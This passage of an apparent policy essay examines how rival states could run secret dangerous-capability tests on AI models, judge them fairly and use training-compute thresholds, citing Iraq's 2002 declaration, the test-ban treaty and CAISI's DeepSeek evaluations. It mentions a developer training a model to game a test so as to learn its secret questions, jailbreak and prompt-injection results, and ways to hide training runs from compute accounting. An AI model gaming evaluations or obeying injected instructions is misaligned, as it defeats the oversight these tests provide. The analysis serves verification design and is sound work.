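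The questions are more exposed because the most valuable facts about them can be very short. A developer could train a model to answer questions about drying yeast correctly and get everything else wrong. If it scored 60 out of 200, the developer would know that 60 questions were about drying, and could guess which step worries British intelligence. The list of approved operations would not prevent this, because it restricts what the code does and this behavior is stored in the model's weights.

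With a pass-or-fail result, the same model would fail, and the developer would learn only that no more than 120 questions were about drying. The developer could learn more by submitting other specially trained models. Twenty runs could reveal at most 20 bits through verdicts, compared with about 153 through total scores. The parties should therefore agree on a maximum number of runs and release the least detailed result that the agreement needs.

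They should also insist on testing the model that the company's customers use. This would discourage the company from submitting a model that answers only questions about drying yeast, since such a model would keep few customers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running benchmarks in an enclave and publishing the signed results in a public registry, so that users can check that they are talking to the model that passed. This works only if the company also serves its customers from enclaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service.

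These limits cover only the official result. An error message or the length of the run can also leak information, so the enclave should send the same kind of message at a fixed time whatever happens inside. It should also require both parties' consent to restart a failed run, because otherwise a developer could crash the test on purpose to get extra attempts.

### Who may read the replies

In AVERI's trial, the replies left the enclave because AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. This did Google little harm, since anyone can get replies from Gemini by asking it questions. It also let AVERI notice if a model refused everything or answered with nonsense.

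For the yeast test, British experts could read the Chinese model's replies in the same way. If one reply contained a drying method that no British expert had heard of, Britain would learn it from a test meant to measure the danger. The Chinese company could not see that reply, so it could not challenge the mark or fix the model. The company could probably guess the question if Britain showed it the reply.

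Grading is more restricted in the croissant test, because a model's answer may become Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it. Only people with the right clearance could then grade the answers. If the test were American, the graders would normally be American too, and China would again have to trust their scores.

The enclave could mark the replies itself and then delete them. To mark free-text answers, the evaluator could put a second language model in the enclave, much as MLCommons uses special models to judge replies to AILuminate. But automatic markers make mistakes, and nobody can find those mistakes once the enclave has deleted the replies. This approach also rules out expert red-teaming, in which a person has to read each reply before deciding what to ask next.

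As a compromise for the yeast test, Britain and China could keep the replies encrypted and split the key between them, so that neither could read the replies alone. If they disagreed about a score, they could decrypt 20 replies at random and have a biologist from each side check the marks. Britain would then replace those 20 questions. The croissant test would first need an agreement under section 144(d).

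## Whether states without weapons secrets can accept the results

Suppose Britain, the United States and China agree that any AI model scoring above 60% on their secret yeast test is dangerous, and ask every other country to accept the rule. A Brazilian company's model then scores 66%. The cryptographic commitments match and the sealed computer worked correctly, but no Brazilian helped to write the questions. If the test had involved weapons secrets, no Brazilian could have read the questions either. Brazil's government has to decide whether to restrict one of its own companies on the word of three governments whose companies compete with it.

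### What Brazil might suspect

The states that wrote the test may have chosen a pass mark that spares their own companies. Only they can run the test on their companies' unreleased models before negotiations begin. If those models score 52, 55 and 58, and the leading foreign models score 63 and 66, then failing any model that scores above 60 would look like an ordinary choice of a round number but would fail only the foreign models. A commitment would prove that these states did not move the mark later, but not that they chose it without knowing the scores. The American cyber threshold is classified, so outsiders can't even see the number.

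*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. A Brazilian official is unlikely to trust the administration more than its American critics do.

The authors could also allow foreign models more attempts at each question. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt. It will score about 30% if the testers allow one attempt per question, and about 83% if they allow five and count the question as correct when any attempt succeeds. An author could give its own company's model one attempt and the Brazilian model five, with the same questions and pass mark.

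Brazil's broadest complaint would be that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty gain another permanent privilege if they write the AI tests. They are already the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The treaty's other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other governments think they have done too little to keep that promise.

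The same resentment surfaced in 1996, when governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear test explosions. According to the Acronym Institute, 13 non-aligned countries thought the draft preamble was inadequate and submitted their own proposals in July, too late to change it. India refused to sign the finished treaty, partly because it set no timetable for disarmament.

### The non-proliferation reply

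The states that wrote the test can reply that they are not free to share the answer key. A nuclear power that gave Brazil an answer key about the croissant might break its promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. Brazil also has its own reasons to want the key kept secret, since it would be no safer if a hundred governments had the key and one of them lost it.

This reply is strong for questions and answers about nuclear weapons but weaker for yeast, because many countries without nuclear weapons have excellent biologists. It doesn't justify hiding the pass mark, the number of attempts or how the authors treated their own companies, since none of these would help anyone build a weapon. Governments that withhold material on non-proliferation grounds should therefore expect other governments to ask for everything else.

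### Iraq's weapons declaration

In November 2002 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages on 7 December. The Council had five permanent members with nuclear weapons and ten elected members without them.

The next day they reached a compromise in which the permanent members would get the full text and the elected members would get a version without details that might help other countries make weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*. *Security Council Members Fume as they Await Iraq Report* (Rizvi, 2002) reported that the United States took the document first, despite an earlier understanding that UN inspectors would have time to review it before anyone distributed it. All five permanent members had copies by 10 December. The elected members received about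 3,000 edited pages on 18 December, one day before the Council met to discuss them, according to RFE/RL (2002).

The IAEA edited the nuclear part of Iraq's weapons declaration, and UNMOVIC, the UN commission that had replaced UNSCOM, edited the chemical and biological part, according to UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002). The IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"* listed for the Council the kinds of material the agency had removed: weapons technology, Iraq's attempts to develop it, and anything that could serve as a shopping list for sensitive equipment. The agency called its cuts minimal. AI test designers could likewise list the categories of material they withhold, with a reason for each.

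The editing delayed the inspectors' own analysis. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, Blix (2002) explained that UNMOVIC, which he led, had had the text a week longer than the elected members. But his analysts had spent that week preparing the edited version, so his own assessment was provisional.

Syria, an elected member, objected publicly. Its ambassador attended the meeting on 19 December but did not take part. He said he could not evaluate a text he had not fully seen or be party to conclusions about it (UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier*, 2002). Rizvi reported that diplomats from Mexico and Norway were also upset but made no public statements, and that a former UN official in Iraq complained of a "caste system" in the Council. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, replied that the aim was to use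 the expertise of declared nuclear powers. When a journalist asked Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, whether the arrangement was democratic, he said the Council was "a master of its own deliberations" (Scoop's *UNSC decides to release Iraqi declaration to some*).

The worry about spreading weapons information was reasonable, since Syria itself had chemical weapons, which it declared when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. But the permanent members still disagreed after reading the full text of Iraq's declaration. On 19 December 2002 the American ambassador, John Negroponte, called Iraq's omissions another "material breach", while the Russian ambassador said that nobody had provided evidence of continuing weapons work and that the inspectors should judge. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators did not find the stockpiles their government had described.

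Full access therefore doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. Brazil might learn more from hearing that American and Chinese experts both read the yeast questions and agreed about them than from reading a heavily edited copy itself.

### The test ban's shared data

The CTBTO, which monitors the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, treats its members equally. The treaty provides for 321 stations that detect explosions through the ground, oceans and air, or sample the air for radioactive material. A data centre in Vienna sends member states both raw and analysed results, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Member states get a first automatic list within an hour of a suspicious event and a bulletin checked by analysts within two days.

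Each state, not the centre, decides for itself whether a country has tested a bomb. Under the treaty, published by the CTBTO (2023), the centre's reports are "without prejudice to final judgements". The protocol, also published by the CTBTO, lets members ask for the centre's methods of analysis and have their own software installed on its computers to analyse the data differently.

A country that cannot analyse data gains little from the right to see it. The CTBTO's National Data Centres-for-All Initiative therefore trains specialists and installs equipment in poorer countries. People from 12 countries, including Bolivia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Yemen, attended one of its courses in Vienna in 2024.

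An AI agreement can copy only part of this. Nobody can learn to build a bomb from a seismic recording, but the yeast questions might help someone grow yeast. The closest equivalent would be a table that leaves out the text of the questions and shows, for each one, whether each model was right, how many attempts it had, and whether it refused. Brazilian statisticians could use it to recalculate the scores and check that the authors had treated every model alike. Such a table reveals more than a total score, so the authors might show it to governments in confidence, and only for models that are no longer changing.

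The treaty also shows how hard it is to get everyone to join. PacLII's legal database entry, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), lists it as not yet in force, because all 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first. The monitoring network works anyway, because governments let the organisation build it without waiting for the treaty to take effect. States could likewise start sharing AI test scores before they agree on what a bad score should lead to.

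### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The American centre CAISI has already tested a rival country's models and published the results. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

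These findings are serious, and the gap on malicious requests is too large to be an accident of sampling. But the announcement did not sound neutral. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which a Chinese examiner would probably not have chosen to measure.

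In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted the phrase "adversary AI" and presented the security findings as American claims. In Washington, Budd described the evaluations as part of a "fight to maintain American leadership in AI". Both the article and Budd treat CAISI as an examiner working for one of the competitors, which Budd considers a good thing.

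The second evaluation, in May 2026, was more restrained. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covered nine benchmarks in five subjects and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models that were two months old. To guard against unfairness, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was running properly.

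The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. Where CAISI used several benchmarks in a subject, the figure is their plain average.

| Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Software engineering | 59 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
| Natural sciences | 82 | 81.5 | 87.5 |
| Mathematics | 96.3 | 93.7 | 98.3 |

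If all five subjects count equally, Opus 4.6 beats DeepSeek's model by about 71 to 63. If only science and mathematics count, DeepSeek's model wins by about 89 to 88. CAISI could not have picked the subjects after seeing the scores, but it still had to pick them, and an examiner in Beijing might have picked others without cheating. For a weapons agreement the choice is somewhat easier to defend, because hacking obviously matters more than school mathematics. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges, so the most relevant figure is also one of the less certain ones.)

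Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, and DeepSeek's model did badly on both. On PortBench, which CAISI built, the model scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. The gap might mean that DeepSeek had trained its model on public questions, or that PortBench happens to suit American models. Nobody outside CAISI can tell until it publishes the detailed description it has promised.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI ran its model on rented machines without needing permission. CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models under signed agreements. The difference has a practical reason, but a Chinese official would still notice that American companies can negotiate, unlike DeepSeek. Published weights also help Brazil, which can run the public benchmarks on DeepSeek's model itself and check whether it gets the same scores as CAISI.

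### Five remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate secret questions from several states | One author's bias | Few states can write nuclear questions |
| Joint authorship of open questions | Outsiders' lack of a say | Developers can train on the questions |
| Independent review of the method | Unequal treatment of models | Reviewers may not see the questions |
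| A right to demand a retest | Mistakes about a particular model | Somebody has to write new questions |
| Sunset dates | Outdated tests and permanent privileges | A state can let the rule expire on purpose |

Writing test questions jointly is the easiest option to start. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals who write benchmarks together face only limited risks, provided the subjects are not sensitive. They also warn that states and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests. They cite Chinese use of telecommunications standards against foreign companies, though they consider such misuse exceptional. Brazil should therefore expect the committee that writes the open questions to argue about national and commercial interests as well as baking.

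Independent reviewers could check the number of attempts, the marking rules and the treatment of refusals without reading the secret questions. They could also insist on a pass mark defined by comparison with a public model, for example "no better than model H at teaching people to grow yeast". Brazil, for instance, cannot interpret a score of 60% on a hidden test, but it can examine model H for itself.

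Negotiators could adapt the test-ban treaty's detailed procedure for resolving doubts to AI retests. Under the treaty, a state must answer a question about its compliance within 48 hours. If the answer does not satisfy the other side, it can request an inspection by a team that includes nobody from either country. The report includes the inspected state's comments, and a state that abuses the procedure can temporarily lose the right to request inspections. These rules are untested in practice because the treaty is not in force. In an AI retest, Brazil would need new questions from a different author, since its company may have learned something from the first attempt. For the croissant, excluding citizens of the states that wrote the questions could leave nobody who is allowed to read them.

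An expiry date stops a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent. The nuclear test-ban treaty schedules its first review ten years after it enters into force, which is much too slow for AI, where models can outgrow a test within a year. If the test expired annually, whoever wrote it would have to justify the questions and pass mark again each year. But if all restrictions end when a test expires, a state with a dangerous model can escape them by delaying the replacement. The parties should agree in advance that the old restrictions stay in force until a new test is ready, up to a fixed time limit.

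### When three tests disagree

Suppose the United States, Britain and China each write a secret yeast test with a pass mark of 60. The Brazilian model scores 72 on the American test, 70 on the British one and 41 on the Chinese one. Whether the agreement covers the model depends on how the parties combine the scores.

The error rates in the table assume that each test gives the wrong verdict on one model in ten and that the errors are independent. Real errors would overlap, because the people who write the tests read the same journals.

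| Rule: the agreement covers a model if... | Brazilian model | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | What one dishonest author can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one score is above 60 | Covered | 0.1% | 27% | Get any model covered |
| Most scores are above 60 | Covered | 2.8% | 2.8% | Decide the result if the other two disagree |
| The average is above 60 | Covered, with 61 | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | Pull the average up or down |
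| All three scores are above 60 | Not covered | 27% | 0.1% | Exempt any model |

Averaging the scores is the worst of these rules for settling a dispute. With 200 questions in each test, the average has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a result of 61 is too close to the threshold to be decisive. The average is also easy to manipulate. If China had made its questions slightly harder and the model had scored 37 on them instead of 41, the average would have fallen to 59.7, below the threshold.

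A majority rule is harder to manipulate, since a Chinese score of zero would not have changed the result. Brazil could still object that the United States and Britain are close allies who share intelligence, so their two tests may amount to little more than one opinion. Requiring a majority that includes China would give China a veto. A better solution for the yeast is to add authors from outside both camps. Brazil, India and South Africa all have biologists who could write a good test, and with six authors the parties could require four scores above 60. They could not do this for the croissant, because Brazil and South Africa have no nuclear weapons scientists to write the questions and India would not share what its scientists know.

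Before counting votes, the parties should check whether the tests are equally hard. They could run all three on a public model that everyone agrees is on the borderline. If it scores 60 and 59 on the other two tests but 31 on the Chinese test, the Chinese test is harder, and the Brazilian model's 41 on it is also above the line. CAISI's second evaluation used a more precise method borrowed from school exams. It estimates each question's difficulty from which models got it right, and each model's ability from which questions it answered correctly. The method uses only the marks, so three states could put their secret tests on one scale without showing each other the questions.

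If the borderline model scores 60, 59 and 61 instead, the tests are equally hard and the Chinese one probably measures something different. The test writers could disclose a few randomly chosen questions to find out what. The American and British tests might be mostly about feeding the yeast, and the Chinese one about drying it. If drying is the step where amateurs fail, the 41 is the most informative of the three scores, and the majority has covered a harmless model.

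## Using training compute when tests cannot be shared

The three governments could avoid arguing about whose yeast test is right if their agreement used training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making a model, to decide which models it covers. They could publish the limit, Brazil could apply it to its own companies, and inspectors would need to understand computers but not yeast. The drawback is that training compute does not measure what a model can do.

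### Counting the calculations

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

You can estimate a language model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

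The parties have to agree on which parameters to count when they estimate training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters used on each token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the sensible figure because the others do no calculation for that token. Counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times as much.

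An inspector can make a second estimate of training compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run. An NVIDIA H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, about 3,250 of these chips reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The two estimates should roughly agree, so the inspector can use one to check the other.

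### Thresholds in laws and treaty drafts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), only developers of models with "systemic risk" have substantial risk-management duties under the Act. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer can argue that its model is an exception but has to prove this to the European Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

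California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, and apply many of their duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, propose the strictest limits. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban large training runs.

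| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must publish information about new models and report critical incidents, and large ones must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
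| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Nobody may train above the limit | Proposed in November 2025 |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training first | Proposed in November 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report training and safety tests to the government | Signed in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

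Other treaty proposals set thresholds between these figures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites proposals by Trager and others for a threshold of 10^24 and by the campaign group PauseAI for 10^25.

### Checking another country's total

A developer can understate its training compute, so other states would want to check the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose locating the chips first. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Later chips might show their location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world, provided nobody can extract the secret keys inside them.

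The next step is "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too little time was left for a forbidden training run. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100s. In 90 days they could perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. If inspectors confirm that 90% of this capacity went on permitted work, the remaining 10% is 7.7 × 10^24 operations, which is not enough for a secret run of 10^25 operations.

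The owner could still cheat in two ways. H100s work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the unexplained 10% could hide 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The MIRI draft addresses this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. The owner could also combine the spare time of several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites too.

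Inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing by repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text to customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training.

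Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, and two use outside devices that monitor network traffic or measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until engineers have done much more research.

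Compute accounting doesn't require anyone to reveal weapons knowledge, but it can expose other secrets. Inspectors would learn where a country keeps its chips and how heavily it uses them, and some of those chips may be doing military work. If inspectors repeat part of a training run, they also need protected access to the developer's code and data. The MIRI draft goes further and would give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the training code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and copies of the model on request. The staff would need the code because the draft also restricts new training methods.

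A Chinese inspector might learn more that is useful to China's AI industry from an American company's training code than from 200 test questions about yeast. A treaty that only limits total compute should therefore require much less disclosure than the MIRI draft does.

### Which dangerous models a limit misses

Compute is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. OpenAI has not published either figure. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted the stronger GPT-5.

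Better training methods also make old thresholds less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The table shows how the requirement for an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fall at that rate and at a sixfold rate.

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
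| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed for the ability would fall below the EU's threshold after about 25 months, and at the sixfold rate after about 15 months. The threefold figure is an average for language models in general, and nobody has measured the rate for growing yeast. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They conclude that a lasting limit on compute also requires limits on research into better methods, which would be far more intrusive than a secret yeast test.

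Developers can also pass on a large model's abilities to a small one with little compute through distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's answers. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one 10^24, a rule that counts only the small model's own training would miss 99% of the compute behind its abilities. The parties could count the large model's training as well, but they would then need to know which model's answers the developer used.

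A model can also make up for less training by using more compute when it runs, for instance by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that works this way. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the loophole is real because the laws he reviews do not limit compute at the time of use.

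*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. With equal weights, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 10^17 per answer would rank the same as one that took 10^26 and uses 10^15, because 24 + 17 equals 26 + 15. Negotiators would have to agree on the weights. They would also have to guess how much run-time compute users will pay for, which the developer may not know when it trains the model.

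Monitoring the model's use could help, but not much against a government. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

Specialised biological models are a separate problem because they can be dangerous at a much smaller size. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk. But the Act's rules cover only general-purpose models, and the Commission's guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks well, even if their training took more than 10^23 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model that transcribes speech. The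 maker of a model that designs only yeast would presumably claim the same exemption.

The revoked American order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That would have covered a model of ESM3's size, but not every dangerous model. In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that hundreds or even thousands of biological models are publicly available and that the most harmful may not be the largest.

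### Compute first, then a test

Most of these objections matter less if compute only decides which models to examine. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that compute is currently the best measure for this purpose because it correlates with ability and risk, outsiders can verify it, and developers can measure it early. When a company books the chips, it already knows roughly how much compute it will use, though there is no model yet to run a yeast test on. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the EU at about that point.

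Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and five are dangerous. Ten models exceed the compute threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. The secret yeast test gives the wrong result for one model in ten.

| | Models tested | Dangerous models caught, on average | Harmless models wrongly flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 100 | 4.5 of 5 | 9.5 |
| Test only those above the threshold | 10 | 3.6 of 5 | 0.6 |

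The compute filter saves 90 tests and prevents nearly nine false alarms, but it misses about one additional dangerous model a year. That trade-off is worthwhile if tests are slow and the missed model is only moderately dangerous. It may not be worthwhile if the missed model could help start a pandemic, so the parties could add a cheap public proxy test for models just below the compute threshold.

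The threshold also needs regular revision. A draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil has its members meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical staff could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need approval from an executive council on which the United States and China each have a veto. The European Commission can update the EU's threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so.

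Governments may disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, and there is a practical case for this because the number of large models is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. But if the purpose is to identify every model that can teach people to grow yeast, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. An agreement about weapons should lower its threshold on a schedule, even though this means testing more models.

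The models that the compute filter selects still need the secret test. Somebody has to write the yeast questions, decide which foreigners may read them and convince Brazil that the result is fair. The filter only reduces how often this happens, from 100 times a year to ten.

A treaty could reduce the number of disputes by basing only mild duties on training compute and using the secret test only for serious measures, such as stopping a release. Existing laws mostly take this approach to compute. They require developers to assess risks, publish plans and report incidents, none of which depends on a foreign government's secret questions.

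Another option is to ban all new models above the compute limit without testing them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict these before training. Their ban would therefore stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than its limit of 10^24 FLOP. The ban would also leave existing models in use, including the 50 to 100 that were above the limit by mid-2025. Brazil might reasonably object that countries with large models could keep them while its own companies could not train one.

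### Rules about training data

A treaty could also cover models based on their training data. Johns Hopkins recommends closer scrutiny of any biological model that meets at least one of three conditions: its developer claims it has a worrying ability, it was trained on highly sensitive data, or its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The data condition could cover a small model that falls below the compute threshold, and applying it would not require secret test questions.

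Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, divide biological data into five levels, with stricter controls at each.

| Level | Typical data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a record of who used the data |
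| 2 | Traits, such as which species they infect, of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits, such as how easily they spread, of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants of possible pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known strains | Advance screening of users |

At the top two levels, researchers would take their programs to a secure computer instead of downloading the data. Officials would check the results before they left the computer, and models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay on it. A treaty inspector could use the computer's records to see which models had used the data. The proposal covers only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

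Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus tasks when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data on viruses that infect people, animals and other complex organisms, and it was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. But researchers partly reversed this by training it further on the missing kind of data. Johns Hopkins also cites a study of another protein model, OpenFold, in which removing whole categories of protein structures made little difference. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels will need revision if models can work out a virus's traits from its genetic sequence alone.

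The rules would also have to apply in every country with major biology laboratories, because a dataset that one country restricts is of little use as a trigger if another publishes something similar. Even then, the rules would not cover the Brazilian company's chatbot if it had learned about yeast from journals that anyone can read, though they could cover a small model that learned from new measurements of how yeast survives drying.
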